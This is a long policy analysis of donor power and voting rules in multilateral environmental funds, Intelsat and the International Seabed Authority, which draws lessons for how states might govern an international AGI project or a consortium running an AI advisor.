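In *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, Graham and Serdaru (2020) argue that funding rules can give powerful states the control they usually seek through weighted votes. The most important of these rules concern earmarks, a donor's instructions about how a fund must use the donor's money. Suppose a board with equal numbers of donors and recipients has $100 million, and donors have earmarked $70 million of it for solar power in Asia. The board still votes on every project, but an African country that wants flood defences can compete only for the other $30 million.

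Graham and Serdaru compared climate funds attached to development banks with climate funds in the UN system. Members of the banks accept that influence should follow money, and the banks' funds use weighted voting. In the UN system, states expect equal treatment, so wealthy countries sought permissive rules on earmarks instead. By this account, donors can accept an equal board because they expect to earmark much of the money before the board can allocate it.

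The comparison covers one policy area and a few funds. It is also about the rules donors sought, so it is weaker evidence of how much recipients lost as a result. The Green Climate Fund is a partial exception, because any one board member can block earmarking by region or sector.

Donors can partly steer a fund's spending without earmarking their contributions. In October 2025 Hillary Clifford, an economist at the US Treasury, told the GEF's replenishment talks that the United States did not want to pay more for work on climate change. It preferred biodiversity, plastics, illegal fishing and the high seas, an anonymous source told Devex's *Scoop*. The GEF covers all of these subjects, so other members could keep an important donor interested by giving its priorities a larger share of the programme.

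Donors can also gain influence by lending a fund staff whom they continue to pay. These staff may help write the guidelines or the first draft of a project, which voting records would not show. This influence is hard to measure, and there is little evidence of how much it has mattered at the three funds. The World Resources Institute's *Power, Responsibility, and Accountability* reports that developing countries distrust the older aid institutions partly because donors have used informal as well as formal power there.

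Donors can also take their money elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *International Environmental Financing* (2013) told the US Congress that donors could strengthen the GEF or replace it with other channels. The threat can be implicit. At the Green Climate Fund's July 2026 meeting, the United Kingdom's Kobi Bentley asked for a replenishment that showed the fund's advantage over other climate funds. Some people make these comparisons from inside more than one fund. Australia's Richard Bontjer was co-chairing the GEF's Council that summer while serving as an alternate member of the Green Climate Fund's board.

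### Fixed shares and voluntary pledges

The Multilateral Fund's assessed contributions remove part of this bargaining, because a donor with a fixed share cannot offer an extra $50 million in return for a policy it likes. Contributions to the GEF and the Green Climate Fund are voluntary, and a pledge may depend on a later decision by a parliament that has no seat on the board.

| Fund | What determines a donor's share | Latest round | Compared with the previous round |
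|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | UN scale of assessments | $695 million for 2027–2029, about half of it carried over | 28 percent lower |
| GEF | The donor's own pledge | $3.9 billion for 2026–2030, before later pledges | 26 percent lower |
| Green Climate Fund | The donor's own pledge | $10.64 billion confirmed for 2024–2027 | Slightly higher |

The Multilateral Fund, which has assessed contributions, shrank about as much as the GEF did. A fixed scale stops one donor from leaving the others to pay its share, but the donors can still agree on a smaller total. The Multilateral Fund's donors also had a better justification for a cut than the GEF's did, since so much of the earlier money was still unspent.

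A fixed scale seems to help with payment, judging by how reliably donors paid the Multilateral Fund in its first two decades. At the GEF, the United States accounts for nearly all the arrears. In October 2025 it owed $88.0 million from the replenishment that began in 1998 and $150.2 million from the one that began in 2022, according to the Global Environment Facility's *Financial Considerations for the GEF-9 Replenishment* (2025). Egypt and Nigeria owed the remaining $1.6 million. Neither the GEF nor the Multilateral Fund can force a government to pay, so an assessment works mainly because donors prefer not to be seen breaking it.

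### The United States leaves

US funding for the Green Climate Fund had been uncertain for years. When donors met in Bonn to pledge for 2024–2027, the US representative could not announce an amount because of the country's budget process, as Alkousaa and Abnett reported for Reuters. The conference raised about $9.3 billion without the United States.

In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $4 billion that earlier administrations had promised the fund. Soon afterwards the United States also left the board of the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, which helps developing countries with the harm climate change has already done. It had joined almost 200 countries in agreeing to the latter fund only in 2023. JURIST's *US withdraws from board of UN climate damage fund* describes the Treasury letter announcing the withdrawal.

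Congress was moving in the same direction. According to Hill Heat's *House Appropriations Committee* (2025), a committee of the House of Representatives took up a spending bill in July 2025 that barred money for the Green Climate Fund, for any loss-and-damage compensation, and for the Clean Technology Fund, which works through the development banks.

On 8 January 2026, the United States withdrew from the Green Climate Fund and gave up its board seat, with immediate effect (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the fund "radical" and said its goals conflicted with affordable, reliable energy. The withdrawal was part of a wider departure. Argus Media's *US exits UN climate change bodies, climate fund* (2026) counted 66 organisations that the United States was leaving,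 including the UN climate convention. Only parties to the convention may sit on the fund's board, so the country would have lost its seat anyway by leaving the convention.

The other developed countries filled the seat within seven weeks. Sweden's Leif Holmberg, one of the board's co-chairs, wrote to the fund on their behalf on 25 February to nominate Austria's Jose Delgado as the member and Australia's Bontjer as the alternate (Holmberg, 2026, *Announcement of the formation a new board seat*). Both countries had apparently shared seats led by others, because the letter adds that the Norwegian and Italian seats would need new alternates.

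When the largest economy in the world left, the balance of votes between donors and recipients did not change, because the board assigns seats to groups. A departing country's vote passes to other donors even though the country takes its money with it. If votes had been weighted by current contributions, recipients that paid something would at least have gained a slightly larger share.

The money did not stop either, at least not immediately. The fund said in January that it could pay for every approved project from existing resources (Green Climate Fund, 2026). It had approved a record $3.26 billion in 2025, the year it lost the American pledge. The board began 2026 with more than $4 billion available for new projects (Schalatek and Adams, 2026). It approved 18 of them in March, worth $960 million, and ten more in July, worth $369 million.

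These figures make the loss look smaller than it was. The cancelled $4 billion equals more than a third of the $10.64 billion in confirmed pledges for the current period. By May 2026 the fund had paid out only $6.5 billion of the $20.2 billion it had approved over ten years, so a missing pledge will mostly reduce what it can approve later. Schalatek and Adams doubt that the next replenishment, for 2028–2031, will match the present one. The fund used to talk about raising $50 billion in total by 2030, which would have required about $20 billion in that round, but now says much less about it.

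A fund that already holds the money can keep operating for several years after a donor leaves, but an AI system running on the departing state's computers probably could not last that long.

### Why the GEF kept its American money

The United States treated the GEF differently. Congress asked for $150 million for it in the 2026 budget and Trump agreed. Little Bunker (2026) quotes one observer who attributed the funding to pressure from Congress and a new emphasis on biodiversity, plastics and oceans. That emphasis matches what Clifford had told the replenishment talks a few months earlier.

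The $150 million is a poor guide to the American share of the GEF's new replenishment. It almost equals what the United States still owed from the previous round, so it may only pay off that balance. It is unclear how much, if anything, the country has pledged for 2026–2030.

The total is also uncertain. The Global Environment Facility's *GEF approves $232.5 million in new projects and endorses $3.9 billion replenishment* (2026) reports that donors pledged $3.9 billion in April and the Council endorsed that figure in June. Donors could add to it until the World Bank adopted the final resolution, expected in July. On 26 October, the Global Environment Facility's *Press Releases* page announced another $500 million for the GEF and a separate biodiversity fund that it manages. Even if all of that went to the GEF, the total would be $4.4 billion, well below the previous round's $5.3 billion.

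Voting rules might explain the difference between the two funds. Only the GEF gives a donor more weight for paying, so the United States may have left the other fund because its money bought less control there. Graham and Serdaru's argument could support this explanation.

But the other evidence doesn't fit. The United States still had a seat in 2026 on the Multilateral Fund's committee, where recipients also hold half the seats. It also cut funding for institutions that give larger contributors more votes. The 2026 foreign aid bill reduced or ended funding for the African Development Bank's group and for the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Fiscal Year 2026 Foreign Affairs Appropriations, Explained*. The bill maintained funding for the GEF. A government spokesperson told Reuters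 that the African Development Bank's fund for the poorest countries had "a disproportionate focus on climate change, gender, and social issues".

The subject of a fund's work is therefore a much better predictor of what the United States did than the fund's voting rule. The GEF could offer projects on fisheries and plastics to a government that disliked climate policy, while the Green Climate Fund had only climate projects to offer. A weighted vote might have given the United States more influence over those projects, but an administration that wanted none of them would hardly have stayed to get it.

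### What the remaining donors asked for

The American cancellation also changed the argument among the remaining countries. changemakr.asia reports that at the next board meeting, members for Germany and Sweden encouraged new contributors, including high-income developing countries, to come forward. Saudi Arabia, which would have been one of them, called the idea "unacceptable".

The dispute returned in Dushanbe in the summer of 2026, when the board had to start preparing the next replenishment. Donors, who had made a voting rule their condition for new money in 2019, now wanted the fund to use new kinds of financing. The fund's staff had drafted a policy that would let contributors offer guarantees (promises to cover certain losses) and let the fund take more loans. It also included philanthropies and private investors as possible sources of money. France's Stéphane Cieniewski complained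 that five countries supplied two-thirds of the fund's resources and said this was hard to justify to taxpayers.

Recipients objected that rich countries owed climate finance under the UN convention and were trying to pass that duty to others. They also worried about control, and Pakistan's Danyal Hasnain wanted non-government contributors to have no decision-making rights. Saudi Arabia's Mohammad Ayoub called the draft's wording about taking account of the priorities of alternative funding sources "earmarking just phrased in a different way".

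The recipients won the argument over the text. A small group from both halves of the board dropped the disputed policy from the decision, and the board adopted a mostly procedural version by consensus. It postponed the policy to its first meeting of 2027. Several donors were unhappy. Germany's Annette Windmeisser told the least developed countries and small islands that rejecting new sources of money "will make your countries poorer". Hasnain called this "divide and rule", and Ghana's Antwi-Boasiako Amoah complained of intimidation.

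Chatterjee, like Bose, writes for Third World Network, but the quotations from both sides are long enough to show what each side could do. The recipients could keep the donors' conditions out of the decision because the board needed the recipients' agreement. Their only answer to Windmeisser's point was that the donors were obliged to pay, and the donors will decide in 2027 how far they accept that.

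The United Kingdom told the fund that it would halve its pledge for the current period because the government was cutting its aid budget, but the country kept its place on the board. An equal board protects the votes of poor countries that cannot pay, and also those of a rich country that decides to pay less.

### Have equal votes changed where the money goes?

Answering this question properly would require two similar funds with the same donors but different voting rules, and no such pair exists. The three funds began at different times and for different purposes, and their members chose the rules partly based on the disagreements they expected. The available research is therefore better evidence of how donors and recipients use their power than of what an equal vote adds.

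The Green Climate Fund's spending is mixed evidence of recipients' influence. Developing countries generally prefer national projects that their own institutions run. Of the 168 organisations approved to carry out the fund's projects, 113 are national or regional bodies from developing countries. Schalatek and Adams found that these bodies handle only about 20 percent of the approved money, and that this share has barely changed. The other 55, mainly development banks and UN agencies, handle the rest. More than half of the money now goes into larger programmes, which often cover several countries.

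Equal votes were not enough to change this. The large agencies have the staff to write long proposals that meet the fund's standards, and a board that votes on finished proposals can only choose among those it receives. Recipients may also accept the arrangement because it brings money sooner than building up their own institutions would.

Recipient countries have done better on questions that the board decides directly. Donors wanted few regional offices, or at least offices that added nothing to the fund's costs. The board approved regional offices in 2025, and the next year it added a smaller one in Fiji to the four it had chosen elsewhere. This is a modest gain for countries that pay little or nothing into the fund, but they won it against the stated wishes of the largest donors.

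Older research on environmental aid gives more weight to donors' preferences. Buntaine, Buch and Parks (2014) write that these preferences drive environmental management perhaps more often than any other area of World Bank lending, citing earlier work that includes Keohane and Levy's *Institutions for Environmental Aid* (1996). Strong donor influence is to be expected at the World Bank, where votes follow shareholdings.

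Buntaine and colleagues also explain why such influence may achieve less than donors hope. Governments that need continued aid have a reason to choose targets they can easily meet. For example, they may set up an environment agency because creating an office is easier than making it enforce anything. Countries with the weakest institutions have the strongest reason to do this, so they may gain least from aid that rewards results.

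A recipient without votes still controls what happens inside its own borders. Some of the influence that recipients gain from an equal board may therefore replace influence they would otherwise have used later, by complying only on paper. The Multilateral Fund's high rate of compliance is consistent with this, since its recipients had helped write the rules they followed. But the ozone treaty had other advantages, so the evidence is not conclusive.

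### Why developing countries still ask for such boards

Developing countries have kept asking for equal boards, and sometimes for boards on which they have a majority. They should have lost interest by now if donors could get their way by other means. Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on the loss and damage fund's board, and most of the 16 on the board of the Adaptation Fund, another UN climate fund.

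*Rethinking governance in international climate finance* argues that climate finance, unlike development aid, is restitution that rich countries owe for the harm they have caused, so the countries receiving it should control how to use it. A donor may reasonably ask for a say over a gift, but someone paying compensation has a weaker claim to decide how the victim spends it. Few donor governments accept this reasoning in full, as the argument in Dushanbe showed.

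The other, more practical reason is that a board's decisions can determine whether a small country gets anything at all. The total matters most when donors set it, once every three or four years. In between, boards decide who qualifies, whether help comes as a grant or a loan, and how much paperwork a ministry has to complete.

The GEF has become the main target of this complaint. It also runs the Global Biodiversity Framework Fund, and its Council makes that fund's decisions. By early 2025, twelve developed countries had pledged only $383 million to the fund, and the most vulnerable countries said the money was not reaching them. Some called for an independent fund after the current arrangement ends in 2030, according to a report carried by changemakr.asia.

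Governments negotiating a global treaty against plastic pollution have had the same disagreement. They have agreed that the treaty needs a way to help poorer countries comply, but have disagreed over whether to create a dedicated fund or use an existing one. The GEF is the obvious existing candidate because it already serves six environmental treaties.

The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Dedicated Multilateral Fund* argues for a new fund. The agency is a campaigning organisation and presents one side, but its comparison of existing funds is useful. A treaty that relies on an existing fund also takes on that fund's board, voting procedure and habits. The members of the plastics treaty could send guidance to the GEF, but the GEF's Council would decide how to turn it into project criteria. The Multilateral Fund's committee works directly under the authority of the Montreal Protocol's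 parties, who choose its members and can change its priorities themselves.

The two funds also differ in legal status. The GEF has no legal personality of its own, and the World Bank is the legal owner of its trust fund, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol gave their fund the legal standing to make agreements in its own name. This difference matters to countries wary of the World Bank.

A new fund would have drawbacks, some of which the agency's own paper acknowledges. The Green Climate Fund has had to negotiate legal protection for its staff country by country, which has delayed projects. Partner organisations must also follow the fund's policies on top of their own, which has caused further delays. Using the GEF would avoid much of this and save the expense of another secretariat. The World Resources Institute nevertheless thinks supporters of existing institutions may have to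 accept some duplication if they want developing countries to trust the result.

Donors might also decline to finance a new fund they cannot control. The Adaptation Fund, where recipients have most of the seats, has struggled to raise even $300 million for 2026. Yet the Green Climate Fund, with its equal board, has $10.64 billion in confirmed pledges for four years, more than twice what donors initially pledged to the GEF for the same length of time. Donors' interest in the subject probably affects these totals more than the voting rule does. A dedicated plastics fund would give recipients more control than the GEF would, and the record gives no strong reason to think it would raise less money.

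## Have powerful states accepted equal voting over something they could develop alone?

Donors to the three environmental funds shared control of money they had already decided to give away. A country that can build an advanced AI system has less reason to share control of it, because it can keep the system for its own use without anyone's permission.

Equal votes are common in other kinds of organisation. According to Forethought, about 45 percent of international organisations after the Second World War used majority voting, 35 percent required unanimity, and only 20 percent weighted their votes. But most of these bodies make rules or recommendations and own nothing that a powerful state would badly want for itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves only 13 of its 35 board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and each seat has one vote, but the agency inspects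 nuclear sites and does not run any member's reactors. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does own advanced technology and gives every member one vote. However, all its members pay, and they founded it because few could afford such machines alone.

Two other organisations are closer to the AI case. Through Intelsat, the United States shared a communications satellite system it could have built alone. The International Seabed Authority licenses deep-sea mining, which only a few countries have the technology to attempt.

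### Intelsat's first voting rule

The United States had a long lead in communications satellites in the early 1960s. In 1962 it set up a private company, Comsat, which raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any other country had signed an agreement. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Americans shared the system anyway because they wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries, and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries. They also needed some cooperation, since other countries would have to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

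European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system, but realised their technology was not good enough and negotiated for the best terms they could get. To save time, the United States dealt first with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and expected developing countries to accept the result later.

Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which depended on its estimated telephone traffic. The 1964 founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gave the United States 61 percent of the votes. The United Kingdom had 8.4 percent, France and West Germany 6.1 percent each, and Vatican City 0.05 percent. Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could make them alone.

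Fourteen kinds of major decision, including the choice of satellites, the budget and large contracts, needed 12.5 more votes than the largest member, the United States, had. The United States could block any of these decisions because the other members had only 39 votes between them. To pass one, it needed at least 12.5 votes from the others. They could stop it by withholding more than 26.5 votes, but this was difficult because the United Kingdom, France and West Germany together had only 20.6.

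On several urgent matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them. The Europeans could therefore delay the first satellites but could not stop them if those three countries sided with the United States.

Countries that joined later, including nearly all the developing members, could together hold at most 17 percent of the votes. They could not block a major decision, but if they held the full 17 percent, they could give the United States the extra 12.5 votes it needed without help from Europe. A seat on the governing committee required 1.5 percent of the votes, held alone or with partners, which meant contributing $3 million of the initial $200 million budget.

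In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously, like the boards of the three funds.

### What the other members won in 1971

The United States had secured a quick agreement on its own terms by promising to negotiate a permanent one later. Talks began in 1969, and the new treaty took effect in 1973. The United States lost its dominant position, as it had expected.

The permanent treaty, reproduced in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), created an Assembly of governments and a Meeting of Signatories, whose members were the governments or telecommunications companies that had invested. In both, each member had one vote and important decisions required a two-thirds majority. A country with the smallest permitted investment therefore had the same vote as the United States. The Meeting of Signatories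 set general rules on which ground stations could connect, how to divide the satellites' capacity and how much to charge, but only on the recommendation of the Board of Governors, whose members did not have equal votes.

Governors on the Board voted in proportion to their members' use of the satellites, but none could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors. If the United States had accounted for 50 percent of the use on a board of 25, each of the other 24 governors would have gained about 0.4 percentage points, a large increase for a very small member. The treaty also allowed up to five seats for groups of at least five small investors from the same region, however little they had invested.

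The Board could pass a major decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States, which had led the system for almost a decade, could no longer veto a decision alone. It could block the first route with its 40 percent of the votes, but it needed three other governors to block the second.

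The members applied a similar idea to amendments, using a double majority much like the GEF's. An amendment approved by the Assembly took effect once two-thirds of the member states, holding two-thirds of the investment, had ratified it. Ratification by 85 percent of the states was also enough, regardless of their investment, which the GEF's rule does not allow.

The United States accepted equal votes on general rules and gave up its veto on the Board, although neither change gave a say to countries that invested nothing. The concessions were also fairly safe, because an American government that disliked a decision had other ways to communicate by satellite. Members could build separate systems after consulting the others, who could only make recommendations, and systems used solely for national security were exempt.

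Intelsat's poorer members benefited as long as the richer ones needed the organisation. When competition forced prices down in rich countries, rules against price discrimination brought them down in developing countries too. By 2001 most developed countries had lost interest in the arrangement, and the members privatised Intelsat.

### The Seabed Authority's four chambers

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put mining of the seabed beyond national waters under an international authority. A 1994 agreement rewrote the rules to satisfy industrialised countries (Centre for International Law, *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*, 1994). The Authority's Council has 36 members with one vote each, but it counts some of their votes in four separate groups, called chambers.

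| Chamber | Members |
|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 |
| Countries with the largest investments in seabed mining | 4 |
| Large exporters of the same minerals from mines on land | 4, at least two of them developing |
| Other developing countries on the Council | 6 chosen for special interests, such as islands and the least developed countries, plus those elected by region |

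If the Council can't reach consensus, an important decision needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three of the four large consumers can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. A majority of the developing countries' chamber can also block a decision. Each side can protect itself, as on the Multilateral Fund's committee, but the smallest chambers make this much easier for a few rich countries.

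Rejecting an application to mine is harder still. If the Authority's technical commission recommends an application, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of its members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two of the four largest investors can block a rejection, since the other two would not be a majority of their chamber. A poor country that worries about damage to fisheries can vote against the application, but if the Council makes no decision, normally within 60 days, the application is approved automatically.

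Financial decisions have a separate safeguard. They must take into account the recommendations of a 15-member Finance Committee, which decides important questions by consensus. The five largest contributors have guaranteed seats on it as long as the Authority needs members' contributions to cover its running costs.

The 1994 agreement also ended two obligations that industrialised countries disliked. Companies no longer had to transfer their mining technology on the Convention's original terms, and governments no longer had to finance the Authority's own mining operation. Developing countries kept equal votes on the Council, but they would have to look for the technology on the open market. The Authority controls permission to mine but has no mining equipment to share.

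### Did the voting rule keep the United States out?

The United States has never joined the Authority. Forethought's survey of voting systems suggests that this is because the Authority would not weight votes, but the survey is rough and other evidence points to other reasons.

The United States signed the agreement in July 1994, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate that October. *Senate Executive Report 108-10* concluded that the agreement had changed the mining rules "in ways that met the objections of the United States". The Congressional Research Service's *The Law of the Sea Convention and U.S. Policy* (2006) records that both the Convention and the agreement took effect without American participation.

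The rules even favour the United States by reserving a seat among the large consumers for the country that had the biggest economy when the Convention took effect in 1994. One supporter of joining, quoted by the website UNCLOS Debate, called this a permanent American seat. Another, in UNCLOS Debate's *Evidence*, argued that a guaranteed seat on the Finance Committee would give the country "an absolute veto" over how the Authority distributes certain oil and gas revenues. That second claim is too strong, because the guarantee for large contributors ends once the Authority can fund itself.

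Other rich countries accepted the same voting rules. By October 2007 every member of NATO except Turkey and the United States had joined the Law of the Sea Convention, according to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 110-9*. Most had waited for the 1994 agreement, so the original rules probably kept industrialised countries away. It is hard to say how much of their reluctance was due to voting, because the agreement removed the obligations on technology and money at the same time.

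After 1994 the main obstacle was the Senate. A treaty needs a two-thirds majority there, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep the United States out, whatever the president wants. Some senators may have objected to the voting rule, but it satisfied the Clinton administration and nearly all of America's allies, so it is a poor explanation for the United States' absence.

The United States is pursuing seabed minerals without joining the International Seabed Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under a 1980 American law, including for areas beyond national waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. The chambers of the Authority's Council protect developing countries from being outvoted by members with mining technology, but not from a country that has the technology and does not join.

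### Fifty-two percent of an AI project

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought prefers Intelsat's first agreement as a model for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. AGI is a broader system than an AI advisor, but the problem of control is similar.

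The plan has nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to computer chip production. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Other countries and companies could buy another 23 percent, although companies would have no votes. The project would reserve the last 10 percent for countries "in good standing", dividing half of it equally and half by population.

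Votes are allocated by equity, and the United States holds 52 percent. Most decisions need a simple majority, so it could make them alone. Major decisions, including which company builds the system, the limits on its basic instructions and when to release it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these, because the remaining 48 percent of the votes falls short of two-thirds.

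Any four founders could block a major decision too, so New Zealand counts as much as Japan here. Countries outside the founding group have no such power. Even if they bought all the equity on sale and could vote with the whole reserve, they would have 33 percent, just short of the third needed to block a decision. The nine founders have 67 percent, barely enough to pass a major decision on their own. Outside votes would matter mainly when the founders disagreed. If a founder with 2 percent opposed a decision, for example, the others would need nearly that much support from outside the group.

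Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) states that the purpose of this design is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States manage the rest. Its list of major decisions omits questions that matter to users of an AI advisor, such as whose requests go first, so the United States would probably settle them. Forethought considers the series a work in progress and does not plan to continue it.

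### What would a country outside the project get?

A country would be in good standing if it trained no very large AI models without permission and did not attack the project's members. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Most poor countries couldn't afford to train such models, so they could easily promise not to, but the promise would give them little to bargain with.

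Their equity would be tiny. If about 190 countries shared the reserve, Lesotho would get roughly 0.03 percent of the project, and India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, about 0.9 percent.

Neither amount would earn a seat on the board of governors, which is open to countries that provide more than 1 percent of the investment. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. One percent of that would be $10 billion, almost as much as the Green Climate Fund's confirmed pledges for four years. Intelsat let small members combine their shares to qualify for a seat, but Forethought's plan has no such provision.

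The plan also doesn't make clear whether the reserved equity carries votes. It gives voting rights to countries that hold equity, which could include every country in good standing. But its draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of membership, which suggests that non-members would have none.

The plan does not explain whether equity without votes counts towards the total when members calculate a two-thirds majority, or whether unsold equity counts while the project sells the 23 percent in stages. The answers also affect the power of the United States.

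| Equity that counts towards the total | American share of the votes | Could the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | No |
| All except the 10 percent reserve | 58% | No |
| All except the 23 percent on sale, if companies hold it or nobody has bought it | 68% | Yes |
| The founders' equity only | 78% | Yes |

In the last two cases, only the separate count of founders would stop the United States from making major decisions alone. The main proposal includes that count, but the draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Forethought presumably did not intend this, and a sentence or two would fix it, but this small gap in the wording could remove the main check on the largest member. A few words about challenging the co-chairs caused similar trouble at the Green Climate Fund.

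Deciding which countries are in good standing is a major decision, so the United States could veto it. The draft doesn't specify whether a country keeps its status until the members vote to remove it or needs approval first. The veto might protect an American ally under the first rule, and would let the United States keep any country out under the second.

### Shares instead of seats

Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more companies, rather than an intergovernmental project, would develop advanced AI. They would operate under the law of a host country, probably the United States, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares. The host would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom argues that property rights are better established than any new treaty would be, and that wealthy investors everywhere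 would have a reason to defend them.

Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In one illustration, an ordinary share has one vote and the most powerful kind has 1,000, so a small group of founders could control a company that many others own. A limit of perhaps 20 percent would stop any one foreign country from buying too much of the company. A government without shares could still regulate the company's products at home, but it would have no vote.

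Bostrom defends the model's fairness by comparing it with a project owned by the US government. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so even if they all had equal stakes, ownership of the project would score about 0.96 on the Gini index, where 1 means that one person owns everything. Share ownership around the world scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison is reasonable for a middle-class saver in Brazil, who could buy a few shares. It is much weaker for the government of a very poor country, whose citizens own almost none, although charities could buy shares on their behalf.

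Forethought's plan is slightly more generous to a state that contributes nothing, since it provides some equity for free. Neither plan has a parity board, and no well-known proposal for building advanced AI jointly appears to have one.

The closest existing model may be Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines. According to Forethought's survey, its board has five seats for donor countries, five for developing countries, and one each for civil society, the vaccine industry and research institutes. Gavi helps distribute vaccines that companies have already developed, and its board does not control those companies' laboratories. Rich countries that accept this arrangement might accept a similar one for access to an AI advisor but refuse it for the advisor's development.

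### How much could outside states ask for?

Supporters of an American majority can point out that in each case, the country with the technology either had a dominant share or could leave without losing much.

| Body | Largest state's votes | Could it pass ordinary decisions alone? | Could it block major decisions alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | 61% | Yes | Yes |
| Intelsat, 1973 onwards | At most 40% on the Board | No | No, it needed three other governors |
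| Seabed Authority's Council | 1 of 36 | No | No, it needs two others from a chamber of four |
| Forethought's AI project | 52% | Yes | Yes |

The United States joined the first two arrangements and stayed out of the third. Three cases are far too few to prove a rule, and the Senate's role weakens the third as evidence. But powerful states have also gotten around equal voting elsewhere by leaving. When some members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade resisted new obligations in the 1990s, the largest economies withdrew from it and founded the World Trade Organization. Countries that wanted to keep trading with them on the same terms had to follow. A government that expected to develop advanced AI first could make a similar threat. It could also argue that every additional partner makes the system's secrets easier to steal.

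Those who think outside states could get more can answer that the United States depends on other countries more for AI than it did for satellites. Forethought lists several threats these countries could make, such as withholding chips or the machines that make them, selling these to China instead, or closing their markets to American AI. It also argues that the threats would not have to be very credible, because its plan would require so little of the United States. But a board with equal votes would require the United States to give up far more control, so the threats behind it would have to be much more credible.

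Most of this leverage also belongs to countries that would be contributors, such as the Netherlands, which can withhold chip-making machines, rather than to countries like Lesotho. Large developing countries such as India and Brazil could close their markets, though this would do some harm to their own people. The smallest states would depend on larger ones to negotiate a rule for developing countries as a group, as China and India did for the ozone fund. China and India could have undone much of the ozone treaty's work by staying out, but a country with little computing power has no comparable way to undermine an AI project.

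Intelsat's history suggests asking for something more modest, a fixed date for renegotiation. Its smaller members got little in 1964 and a good deal more in 1971, when the conference could change the unresolved parts of the new treaty by a two-thirds majority. Forethought's draft copies the idea of a fixed date and calls for a permanent agreement within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

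The timing of negotiations may be worse for weaker states with AI than it was with Intelsat. Intelsat still needed other countries' ground stations and telephone traffic in 1971, so its success had not made those countries less important. An AI system that could do nearly all economically useful work might make its owner much less dependent on foreign workers and suppliers by the time talks began. Outside states would then have less to offer in return for a larger share, so they would probably do better to settle the most important terms, including votes on access, before the system exists.

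## How would each fund's rule work in a consortium running an AI advisor?

Outside states that want to settle their voting rights before an AI advisor exists need to know which decisions those rights should cover. The board would admit members, set the budget and divide the advisor's computing time. It would decide which questions the advisor must refuse and which answers to publish. It would also approve changes to the advisor's instructions, the text that tells it how to behave and whose interests to respect. In the worst case, it would suspend a member's access or switch the advisor off.

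Some of the work of an advisor's board would be like a fund's ordinary work. The board could hear complaints from states whose questions the staff had refused, much as the Multilateral Fund's committee does when staff refuse small projects. But the funds have nothing like the system's instructions. A bad change to those could affect every answer every member gets, whereas a bad grant mostly affects one country.

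### One consortium under three rules

This section uses an invented consortium of 120 states as its example. Twelve of them pay 45, 16, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 percent of the cost, and the other 108 pay nothing. Below, "the leader" means the state that pays 45 percent.

Under the GEF's double-weighted majority, a proposal would need support from 72 states and from contributors that had paid 60 percent of the money. The leader could block any proposal alone, because the other eleven contributors paid only 55 percent. No GEF donor can do this, because none has paid more than 40 percent of the total.

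Any 49 states could also block a proposal, so slightly less than half of the non-contributing states could block one on their own. If all twelve contributors supported a proposal, they would need 60 of the other 108 states to pass it. But the leader and the second-largest contributor have 61 percent of the money, so with 70 non-contributing states they could pass a proposal even if the other ten contributors and the remaining 38 states opposed it.

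The non-contributing states could not pass anything without the leader, even if every other contributor joined them. A limit on the leader's voting weight would help only if it were fairly low. Intelsat's 40 percent limit would leave the other eleven contributors with exactly the 60 percent needed to pass a proposal, so all of them would have to agree. If the limit were 30 percent and the excess were divided equally among the others, as at Intelsat, the leader would need either of the next two largest contributors as an ally to block a proposal.

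On a board like the Green Climate Fund's, with twelve seats for each side, each contributor would have its own seat, and the 108 other states would share the remaining twelve, nine to a seat. On a board like the Multilateral Fund's, with seven seats for each side, the contributors would also have to share seats or take turns. The table assumes that the leader always has a seat and that every member votes.

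| | GEF's rule | Multilateral Fund's rule, 7–7 board | Green Climate Fund's rule, 12–12 board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to pass | 72 states and 60 percent of the money | 10 votes, at least 4 from each half | 20 votes, with fewer than 4 against in either half |
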